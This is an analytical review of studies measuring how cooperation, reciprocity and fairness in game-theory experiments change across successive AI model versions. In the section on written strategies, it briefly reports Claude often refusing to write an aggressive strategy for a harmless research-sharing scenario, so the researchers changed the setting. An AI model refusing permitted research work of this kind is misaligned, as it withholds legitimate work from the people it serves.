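OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, even when compared only with earlier models of the same size. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are reasoning models, unlike their predecessors, so reasoning could have caused the drop rather than any training aimed at cooperation. The full-size models show no lasting decline. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 returned to within about five percentage points of GPT-4.1, a difference well inside the margin of error.

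The paper describes GPT-5.4 as a partial recovery from the collapse in GPT-5 Mini and Nano. Those models are smaller and faced a different mix of opponents, so comparing them with GPT-5.4 reveals little about change over time. Within its own tier, GPT-5.4 recovered from a drop in GPT-5.3, a model the paper does not mention when it discusses the decline.

Google's Flash series gives the clearest evidence of change across generations, because its three models belong to one tier and were tested with the same design. (The paper counts four generations, but one of these is Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, which had a rate of 26.5%.) The rate rose across the Flash models, but in the Pro tier it fell by about 20 points between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1. The fall is less certain than the rise. Although the larger models were all supposed to play the same games, their rates are based on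 56 to 90 cooperation trials, with 61 for Gemini 3 Pro and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some combinations of game and opponent are evidently missing, and the missing ones may differ between the two Pro models.

Only Anthropic's larger models kept nearly the same rate from one version to the next, and both comparisons cover a single update, from 4.5 to 4.6.

The table contains ten steps from one version to the next within a tier. On average, the newer model's cooperation rate differs from its predecessor's by 18.6 points and from the average of all 25 models (39.4%) by 19.3. The predecessor's rate was therefore hardly a better predictor than the overall average. Without the two Anthropic steps it was a worse one, with an average error of 22.8 points compared with 16.2. Ten steps are too few to settle this, but they offer little support for the idea that cooperation usually carries over from one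 version to the next.

### The size of the OpenAI decline

Affonso measures the fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. For each proportion, one finds the angle whose sine is the proportion's square root and doubles it. The difference between the two results is h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.503 − 2 arcsin √0.015 ≈ 1.577 − 0.246 ≈ 1.33

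The paper reports an h of 1.32. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the maximum is π (about 3.14), for a change from 0 to 100%. For the closer match, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, h is 1.07, which is still large. The formula gives extra weight to changes near either end of the scale, where a difference of a few points can multiply a rate several times. It uses only the two rates, so it doesn't account for the number of trials or whether the two models faced the same opponents.

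The paper wrongly warns companies that upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would bring "a model that defects 33 times more frequently". That is impossible, because GPT-4o Mini already defected in 49.7% of its decisions. GPT-5 Mini defected in 93.7%, or 1.9 times as often. The number 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to that of GPT-5 Nano, which defected in 98.5% of its decisions, about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini.

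The models differ much less on other measures. Coordination scores range from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for strategic depth, or how many steps ahead a player reasons about what others will do, range from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso summarizes these spreads with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, Affonso instead emphasizes the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, 48 to 1, which exaggerates the contrast. The coefficient of variation for cooperation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.52, still almost nine times the figure for coordination.

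The choice of games probably accounts for part of the difference. The coordination group includes matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two experts and two players choosing at random would both match about half the time, so good and bad models tend to get similar scores on this game. The contrast is still too large to dismiss, and whatever changed between generations affected cooperation much more than the ability to coordinate.

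### What the average leaves out

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Mini cooperate at similar rates, 56.2% and 50.3%, but play quite differently. Affonso also published round-by-round cooperation rates for some models and, for every model, how often it cooperated after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
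|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

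Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often in round nine. In round ten, when the other player can no longer respond, Opus cooperated about as often as before, while Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated. A company that used Gemini 3 Pro to manage a long supplier relationship might see little difference from Opus until the contract was about to end. GPT-4.1 also stopped cooperating almost completely in round ten, so the pattern is not specific to Google's models.

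Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction. A simpler rule, copying the opponent's previous move, would also produce these figures. Opus nearly always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and hardly ever after a defection. If it did the same in round ten, its 57% cooperation rate there would depend mostly on how many opponents had cooperated in round nine.

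Overall cooperation rose by only 1.9 points between Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, but last-round cooperation rose from 32.2% to 58.9%. Checking only the overall average for drift would have missed this change. The paper's abstract reports 57% last-round cooperation for Anthropic's frontier models, which is about right for three of the four.

The responses to cooperation and defection also help to explain the two largest trends:

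| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models in two different ways. GPT-4.1 Mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o Mini but was far less likely to cooperate after the other player defected. GPT-5 Mini then largely stopped returning cooperation. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models because each new model returned it more often, even though Gemini 3 Flash was the least likely of the three to cooperate after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore a better partner than the earlier Flash models for a player who always cooperates, but a player who defects once, perhaps by mistake, can expect almost no cooperation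 from it in the next round.

Based on these rates, Affonso labels most Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", which punish a defection permanently. The data don't establish that the Gemini models hold grudges, because a tit-for-tat player also never cooperates right after a defection, but it resumes cooperating once the other player does. Telling the two apart would require looking at what a model does several rounds after a defection. The labels are also inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 meets the paper's numerical definition of a grudge-holder but is listed as a strict reciprocator.

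Last-round defection also lowers Gemini's rate of returning cooperation, because Affonso includes round ten in the calculation. Without that round, Gemini 3 Pro's rate would rise from 77.5% to roughly 87%, assuming opponents cooperated about equally often in every round. It therefore probably treated a cooperative partner much as the Claude models did before the last round.

### How much depends on the opponents

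The two designs are hard to compare because a reciprocating model cooperates more when its opponents do. The largest comparison across them is between Anthropic's tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of decisions (39.3% with reasoning switched on), while the four Sonnet and Opus models cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5%. Affonso suggests that more capable Claude models are more cooperative, but of these models only Haiku played against other models, including some that almost never cooperate. No model took part in both designs, so the study provides no direct measure of how much the difference in opponents matters.

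The published figures allow a rough estimate. After round one, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time and Haiku 50% of the time. In those rounds Opus cooperated in 68% of its decisions and Haiku in 37%. If Haiku had kept its own way of responding but had met cooperation as often as Opus did, its rate would have been:

0.724 × 68.5% + 0.276 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

That reduces the gap from about 32 points to 17. Giving Opus the same mix of moves that Haiku faced reduces the gap to 12. The estimate probably overcorrects, since some of Opus's opponents cooperated only because Opus had. Still, a large part of the difference between the tiers could come from the design. The rest probably reflects a real difference between the models, since Haiku was less likely than Opus to return cooperation.

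The evidence for OpenAI's decline is stronger. If GPT-4o Mini had met cooperation as rarely as GPT-5 Nano did, it would still have cooperated in about 33% of rounds, compared with 1% for Nano. The opponents' behavior therefore explains some of the decline, but not most of it. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 cooperated so much more than GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated only 10.5% of the time even after its opponent cooperated. That difference is real, but the two models belong to different tiers.

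The 16 smaller models may not have faced the same opponents either. The number of recorded trials ranges from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, with an average drop of about 200 from one model to the next. One extra opponent would add 190 trials (38 games with five trials each). The most likely explanation is that the dataset records each match between two models under only one of them.

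The number of cooperation trials behind each model's rate follows nearly the same order. If the explanation is right, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate includes matches against all the other small models, while Qwen's comes only from games against itself and the fixed strategies. Models from the same company are mostly next to each other in this order, so the problem affects comparisons between companies more than between generations.

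Affonso's public data include every round, so anyone could recalculate the 16 smaller models' rates using only their games against the fixed strategies. This would make the rates of all 25 models much more comparable.

### A second comparison of two generations

In October 2026, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, by de Melo, Feng and colleagues, reported different results for OpenAI's models in a similar game. The team tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 nearly the same test. The payoffs are those of Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma with 2 points added to each, so the incentives are the same. Each game lasted 20 rounds and was presented as a choice between a green project and a blue one.

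Each opponent followed one of two scripts. A generous opponent always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while taking more than its share. Before the game, the model was told whether its opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it received a picture of the opponent's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

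Claude's cooperation rate was 56.8% in the earlier generation and 56.7% in the later one. OpenAI's rose from 42.9% to 54.4%, whereas cooperation fell among the small OpenAI models in Affonso's data. This rise, together with Affonso's results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, is good reason not to describe OpenAI's models in general as becoming less cooperative. The decline is well documented only for the Mini and Nano tiers.

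The new averages are also close together, with Gemini 3 at 52.3%, but the design makes this likely. Half of the opponents were generous and half extortionate, so any model that cooperates with the generous ones and defects against the extortionate ones will average near 50% cooperation. The later models did roughly that, cooperating in 91.2% of rounds with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Claude's nearly identical averages are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than they seem.

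Other aspects of play did change between generations. An opponent's reputation had a large effect on GPT-4o and a much smaller one on GPT-5.2, which relied more on the opponent's actions. The older models cooperated 11 points more when an opponent's expressions signalled cooperation than when they signalled competition. Among the newer models, expressions had an overall effect only on Gemini 3, and it was small.

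De Melo and colleagues also included a version of the harmony game, in which cooperation is the better option. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' defections were probably mistakes, as with GPT-3.5 in 2023. When older models make such mistakes, a rise in cooperation may show better understanding of the game rather than greater goodwill.

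The newer models had to explain every decision, which can change what a model does, whereas the main results for the older models come from games without explanations. The newer models also played fewer games, 180 each compared with 702 for each older model.

In the last round against generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. The Claude result is consistent with Affonso's figure of 59% for Sonnet 4.6 if that figure is low mainly because many of its opponents had already defected. The GPT-5.2 result matches what Pal and colleagues found for GPT-5, which cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, but here Gemini 3 always did if its generous opponent had a good reputation. Gemini's last-round defection therefore depends partly on what the test tells it about its opponent.

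### Newer models in a different game

The newest models in those two studies belong to the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 generations. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested two later models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. In their game, six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units toward a group target of 120. If the group falls short, there is a known probability that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money.

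An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain, whereas if no one pays, each keeps 40 but risks losing it all. The group does better by reaching the target only if the risk of that loss is above one half. With no risk, any payment is a loss.

When all six players were copies of the same model, four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. The standard prompt may have encouraged this, since it contained two hints at an equal split and a statement that the group "must" reach the target. But Huynh and colleagues found much the same pattern after replacing this wording with neutral terms.

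Most of the models paid less at zero risk when the prompt stated that only their own final payoff mattered. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Several models could correctly identify the strategy with the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but hardly changed their payments to match.

These results can't extend Affonso's series, because the game is different and Huynh and colleagues did not test any earlier OpenAI or Google models. But they show a weakness in using cooperation rates to track changes between versions. A model that contributes an equal share whatever the risk and one that does so only when the risk justifies it behave the same at high risk. If a developer replaced the first with the second, a test run only at high risk would show no change, and the customer would discover the difference when the risk fell.

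## Strategies written by successive models

In the experiments described so far, models made their choices directly, usually one move at a time. A researcher can instead ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance, turn the text into a program and let the program play. Some results from this design hardly change between versions, even those released more than a year apart. Part of this stability comes from how the design measures cooperation, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than it appears.

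### From a written strategy to a tournament

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT-4o) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used the payoffs from Affonso's standard version. Each request specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in ordinary language. GPT-4o then turned all of them into Python code so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison.

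Willis and colleagues had models write strategies because earlier research found that models deciding move by move often missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying the model's moves. A written strategy can also be checked before anyone uses it.

Willis and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game in the language of game theory. The "refine" prompt added a step in which the model criticized and rewrote its strategy. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, then had the model adapt its plan to the game. One of the original situations involved academic researchers deciding whether to share their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

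Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In some tournaments, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite one, to imitate mistakes.

Under the default prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies mostly started by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's moves. They cooperated with each other in nearly every round. Aggressive strategies usually started by defecting. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of rounds against cooperative ones, and Claude's did so in 15%.

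### The Moran process

To see which attitude would spread if agents copied whatever earned the most, Willis and colleagues used the Moran process, a model from evolutionary biology. The population has 12 agents, each with one attitude. Before every match, an agent draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Every agent plays a match against each of the other 11 and adds up its payoffs.
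2. The simulation picks one agent to copy. An agent with twice the total payoff is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The simulation picks another agent at random, regardless of payoff, and replaces it with the copy.
4. If all 12 agents now have the same attitude, that attitude has taken over and the run ends. Otherwise the agents play again.

An attitude that dies out cannot return, so every run ends with one attitude taking over. The attitude that earns least sometimes wins by luck. If all three attitudes earned the same, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The benchmark is therefore 33% for each attitude in a balanced population of four agents per attitude, and 67% for the aggressive attitude in a population that starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents.

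*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the process has no step in which a player decides whether to accept a new strategy. The process therefore leaves out part of how people choose software.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies show how payoffs drive the result. These are the average payoffs per round under the default prompt, without noise:

| Opponent | Aggressive strategies earn | Cooperative strategies earn | Neutral strategies earn |
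|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Cooperative | 1.42 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| Neutral | 1.44 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

In a balanced population, an aggressive agent plays three other aggressive agents, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones. Its average payoffs in those 11 matches add up to about 16.1, compared with 26.5 for a cooperative agent and 26.7 for a neutral one. The four aggressive agents earn 23% of all payoffs, so the simulation copies an aggressive agent 23% of the time but removes one 33% of the time. Their numbers therefore tend to shrink, and they took over in only 4 of 100 runs.

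### Two predecessors and two successors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the protocol to four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith*. The project's first phase had covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic results from that phase with the 2025 results, all under the default prompt.

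| Model | Balanced start: aggressive / cooperative / neutral takeovers | Aggressive majority: aggressive takeovers | Aggressive majority with noise: aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% / 49% / 47% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 49% / 49% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14% / 53% / 33% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% / 53% / 45% | 22% | 52% |

The predecessor and successor in each line have the same rate of cooperative takeovers from a balanced start, 49% for Claude and 53% for OpenAI. In the first phase, the Claude result was interpreted as a sign that Anthropic's models keep their basic strategic disposition across generations, perhaps because Anthropic trains them toward similar goals.

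A simpler explanation is that cooperative and neutral strategies play almost identically. Once the aggressive agents are gone, agents with the two remaining attitudes earn about the same, and which attitude takes over is a matter of chance. If aggressive strategies win 2% of runs, the other two should each win about 49%. Any model that writes weak aggressive strategies and friendly neutral ones will end up near 49% cooperative takeovers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also had 49%. The match between the two Claude models is therefore weak evidence of anything particular to Anthropic.

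The match at 53% is probably partly luck. GPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies earned within 0.01 points of each other against every kind of opponent, so each should have won about 43 of the remaining 86 runs. The cooperative strategies won 53 and the neutral ones won 33. With only 100 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Aggressive takeovers are more informative. From a balanced start, they fell from 14% to 2% in the OpenAI line, which removed the ten-point gap between the two companies' older models. If aggressive takeovers reflected something lasting in each developer's training, the gap should have persisted.

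When populations began with an aggressive majority, aggressive takeovers fell by about two thirds between versions in both lines. GPT-4o's figure is close to the 67% benchmark because no attitude had an advantage at the outset. With eight aggressive agents in the population, its payoffs imply totals of 21.37 for an aggressive agent, 21.38 for a cooperative one and 21.37 for a neutral one. GPT-5.4 Mini's figure of 22% means that its aggressive strategies did much worse than the others even when they began as the majority.

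Noise reverses the trend for Claude. With an aggressive majority and occasional mistakes, aggressive takeovers rose from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the OpenAI models, they fell from 59% to 52%, which could be chance. For a company choosing between the two Claude versions, the better choice would therefore depend on whether moves always went through as intended.

In the first phase, results from balanced starts tentatively suggested that Claude had become more robust to noise. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced cooperative takeovers by 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That difference was not statistically significant, and the results for an aggressive majority suggest the opposite.

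### The payoff index

Zúñiga Bolívar also compares models with an index that divides the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies by the average payoff of its cooperative ones. Each average gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the aggressive and cooperative columns of the table above give:

(1.56 + 1.42 + 1.44) ÷ (1.41 + 2.99 + 2.98) = 4.42 ÷ 7.38 ≈ 0.60

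Its aggressive strategies thus earned about 60% as much as its cooperative ones. This ratio is 0.605 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean that aggressive and cooperative strategies earned the same.

The index for Claude barely moved, although aggressive takeovers in populations that started with an aggressive majority fell from 36% to 12%. The index can miss such a change because it summarizes payoffs in an evenly mixed population, where aggressive opponents have a weight of one third. In a population with eight aggressive agents, most matches are against them.

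The index also doesn't measure how willing a model is to cooperate, because a model can score low by being bad at writing aggressive strategies rather than reluctant to write them. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max wrote the most ruthless aggressive strategies, which never cooperated. Other strategies retaliated, and the aggressive ones earned only 43% as much as the cooperative ones. They took over in 1% of runs from a balanced start. Willis and colleagues interpreted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results as showing that it was less adept than GPT-4o at effective aggression.

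The stability of Claude's index also depends on the prompt. When the prompt had the models criticize and rewrite their strategies, the index rose from about 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, meaning that aggression did almost as well as cooperation. In the OpenAI line, cooperative takeovers rose from 48% to 70% under the same prompt.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Zúñiga Bolívar took the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from the 2025 paper instead of running those models again. The two studies also produced their code differently. In the first phase of Zúñiga Bolívar's study, each company's own model coded its strategies, so an Anthropic model coded those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar says the original study did the same, but Willis and colleagues state that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the code for both older models.

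The choice of coding model can affect the results. When Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini do all the coding for the Chinese models, the cooperative attitude won the most runs in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. With a different coding model, it did so in 9. Cooperative and neutral takeovers are often nearly tied, so a small change can decide which comes first. The pattern of aggressive takeovers changed less.

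In the OpenAI comparison, the newer model, GPT-5.4 Mini, is also a smaller product than GPT-4o. Aggressive takeovers could have fallen because of newer training or because a smaller model writes less effective aggressive strategies.

Neither project had one snapshot write a second set of strategies as a null test. Running the simulation 500 times reduces the effect of chance on who gets copied and replaced, but not on which 25 strategies the model wrote for each attitude. A correction to the first phase suggests that the choice of strategies can matter. An error had left the set for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the refine prompt with only 7 strategies instead of 75. With the full set, the most common winner changed from neutral to cooperative.

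Unlike recorded moves, written strategies can be used again after a provider retires the model. Willis and colleagues published theirs, so a researcher without access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o could use one model to turn the old and new texts into code, then run all the strategies in the same tournament. That would remove the difference in coding, but not the difference in model tier.

### Company or individual model

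According to the first phase, outcomes depended more on which company had trained a model than on the model's generation. Its results for the default prompt hardly support this. From a balanced start, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro thus differed from the other Google model as much as from the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The two Google models belong to different generations and tiers, so either difference could explain the gap.

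*Not a Monolith* makes a similar claim about Chinese laboratories. Aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the four Chinese models averaged 5.0%, the same as the four Western ones. This is a good reason not to treat Chinese models as a single group. Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that a cooperative disposition is set at the level of the laboratory. But the study tested only one model from each Chinese laboratory, so it cannot separate the laboratory's traits from the model's. The 12-point gap between Google's two models is larger than the 8-point range across all four Chinese laboratories.

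### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that more recent models tend to produce worse results for the group when agents put their own gain first. They again had models write strategies, this time with either a "collective" or an "exploitative" attitude, and had them play in groups of 4 to 256.

One of the three games was a public goods game in which contributions were doubled and shared equally. When every agent used an exploitative strategy, groups using DeepSeek R1's strategies still did well, but in groups using Claude Haiku 4.5's, everyone defected and earned the minimum possible.

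The team also simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whichever combination of model and attitude earned the most. In the public goods game, exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 prevailed in all 100 simulations, with groups of both 4 and 64. With groups of 64, the population gained only 12% of what full cooperation would have brought.

This study doesn't compare successive versions. The newer models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and the others are DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. No company appears in both groups, so any difference between the groups could come from developer, size or training method as well as age.

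Some of the good results for older models may also reflect a failure to follow instructions. Mistral 7B's exploitative strategies were almost the same as its collective ones. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 also failed to turn some of their strategies into working code. Willis and colleagues kept only the strategies whose code worked, which probably favored simple ones.

Some bad results also had causes other than selfishness. In a game where half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies followed a rota of who should contribute in each round, although the prompt had ruled out such schedules. These strategies punished other players for not following the rota, even though those players didn't know about it.

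Differences between the games explain much of the remaining conflict with the two-player results. In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a defector by defecting in return, but in a group, withholding a contribution hurts cooperators too. The reward for contributing also shrinks as the group grows. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only about 3% in a group of 64. An aggressive strategy that loses points to retaliation in a two-player game can therefore do very well in a large group.

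The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both projects tested, depended heavily on the game. In the two-player game, it had the highest rate of aggressive takeovers of any model in the first phase, 77% with the prose prompt, noise and an aggressive majority. But in groups of 4 drawing on a shared resource, its collective strategies won 91 of 100 simulations.

The two results don't directly conflict, because no pair of versions moved in opposite directions in the same game. Both show that the outcome depends heavily on which attitude the user asks for. The word used for the attitude also matters. A revised version of the group study tested several synonyms with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the shared-resource game, all three models' strategies for "collective" were closer to their selfish strategies than to the ones they wrote for words such as "altruistic" and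 "prosocial".

### Why written strategies change less than direct play

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same rate of cooperative takeovers, 49%, but in Affonso's direct games Claude returned cooperation 92% of the time and Gemini 54%. The written-strategy design evidently misses some large differences between models and could miss similar ones between versions.

The prompt sets the attitude of each strategy in advance, and that attitude is what direct play is meant to measure. A model that would rarely cooperate without instructions still writes 25 cooperative strategies when asked. The simulation then measures which of the requested attitudes earns the most, and only the neutral strategies give much evidence of what the model does by default.

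An explicit instruction can also make different models play alike. Pal and colleagues added one sentence to a neutral description of the prisoner's dilemma and recorded what five models did after each possible outcome of the previous round. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defecting almost always. Instructions don't always have this effect, as the GPT-3.5 snapshots playing altruists showed. When Pal and colleagues told the models to think about winning, GPT-4o defected almost always but GPT-5 did not.

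Without such a sentence, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both opened with cooperation and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. After mutual defection, GPT-4o kept defecting, but GPT-5 went back to cooperating. Two friendly players never reach mutual defection, so a tournament between cooperative and neutral strategies would barely show the change.

Successive models also draw on the same well-known solutions. Willis and colleagues noticed that both models produced strategies from game theory even when the scenarios were disguised. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with people and AI players, the AI players stated a tit-for-tat strategy in about half of cases, while people did so in fewer than 4%. A new version trained on the same textbooks will probably write much the same strategy, even if it would play differently when choosing its own moves.

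Direct play also tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about its opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that leading models are closing the gap between belief and action in the simplest games, but that the gap reopens when each player has even slightly more options. A written strategy avoids this problem because a program carries it out. If a new version gets better at acting on its beliefs, its direct play may change while its written strategies stay the same.

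The length of the game also affects the measured cooperation rate. Defecting only in the last round lowers a player's rate by 10 percentage points in a ten-round game like Affonso's, but by only 0.1 points in a match of 1,000 rounds. The rate in a long match therefore barely reflects the kind of last-round defection that GPT-5 showed and GPT-4o did not.

Long matches also give both sides time to reward cooperation and punish defection. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, with or without reasoning switched on. The friendly strategies these models write for long games therefore don't show that they would cooperate with a partner they will never meet again.

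## Fairness and aggression across versions

A company that lets a model negotiate needs to know how it divides money as well as whether it cooperates, and a government that consults one in a crisis needs to know how readily it escalates. Researchers have compared successive versions on fairness and aggression less often than on cooperation. One study of fairness gave several generations of OpenAI and Google models the same games with the same wording. Nearly every new study of aggression has changed the scenario along with the models.

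### Offers and gifts

In the best-controlled comparison, *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models each divide 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 rupees (20,000 rupees is about $239). They told the model in half the prompts that it already owned 493 rupees, and in the other half that it owned nothing. Each model answered every combination of game, stake and wealth 150 times at its default temperature. The models proposed divisions but never had to accept or reject one.

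The wording came from an experiment in Northeast India in which 458 people made ultimatum offers. The experimenters wanted to study how responders reacted to low offers, so they pointed out in the instructions that a responder who wants money should accept anything and that a proposer should therefore offer the minimum. People offered 19% on average, about half of what they offer in most ultimatum games. Polachek and colleagues gave the models much the same text and told them to respond as a human would and answer only with a number. They used a shorter version of the hint in the dictator game.

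The table shows averages for the four stakes that people also faced. The dictator averages are calculated from the published results for each stake.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% |

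Polachek and colleagues call two of these models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but they list the API names as gpt-5-2025-08-07 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101. The table follows the API names because they are more likely to show which models answered.

In both model families with more than one generation, offers in the ultimatum game moved away from the selfish minimum and toward an even split. OpenAI's rose from 23% for GPT-4 to 45% for GPT-5, and Google's rose from almost nothing to 38%.

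In the dictator game, by contrast, the other player cannot refuse the division, so caution is not a motive for giving. Gifts from OpenAI's models fell from 49% for GPT-4 to 31% for GPT-5, while gifts from Google's models rose from 8% to 24%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both offered 14 percentage points more when the other player could reject the division, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had offered more when the other player could not.

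The newer models may understand the threat of rejection better, much as GPT-4 understood payoffs better than GPT-3.5. They also reason before answering, unlike their predecessors in the table, which could have the same effect. The instructions are a third possible explanation, because the ultimatum prompt contains a longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator prompt does. A model that follows hints closely would therefore offer less in the ultimatum game. A strategic explanation is unlikely for GPT-3.5. It had the same 14-point gap as the newest models, but its ultimatum offers jumped from 9% of 20 rupees to 39% of 200 and fell back to 10% of 200,000.

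The size of the stake also heavily affects how much GPT-5 gives away. In the dictator game, it gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000, while GPT-4 gave close to half every time. A researcher who tested only the 2,000-rupee stake would have found a drop from 50% with GPT-4 to 13% with GPT-5, but testing only 200,000 rupees would have shown almost no change, from 49% to 47%.

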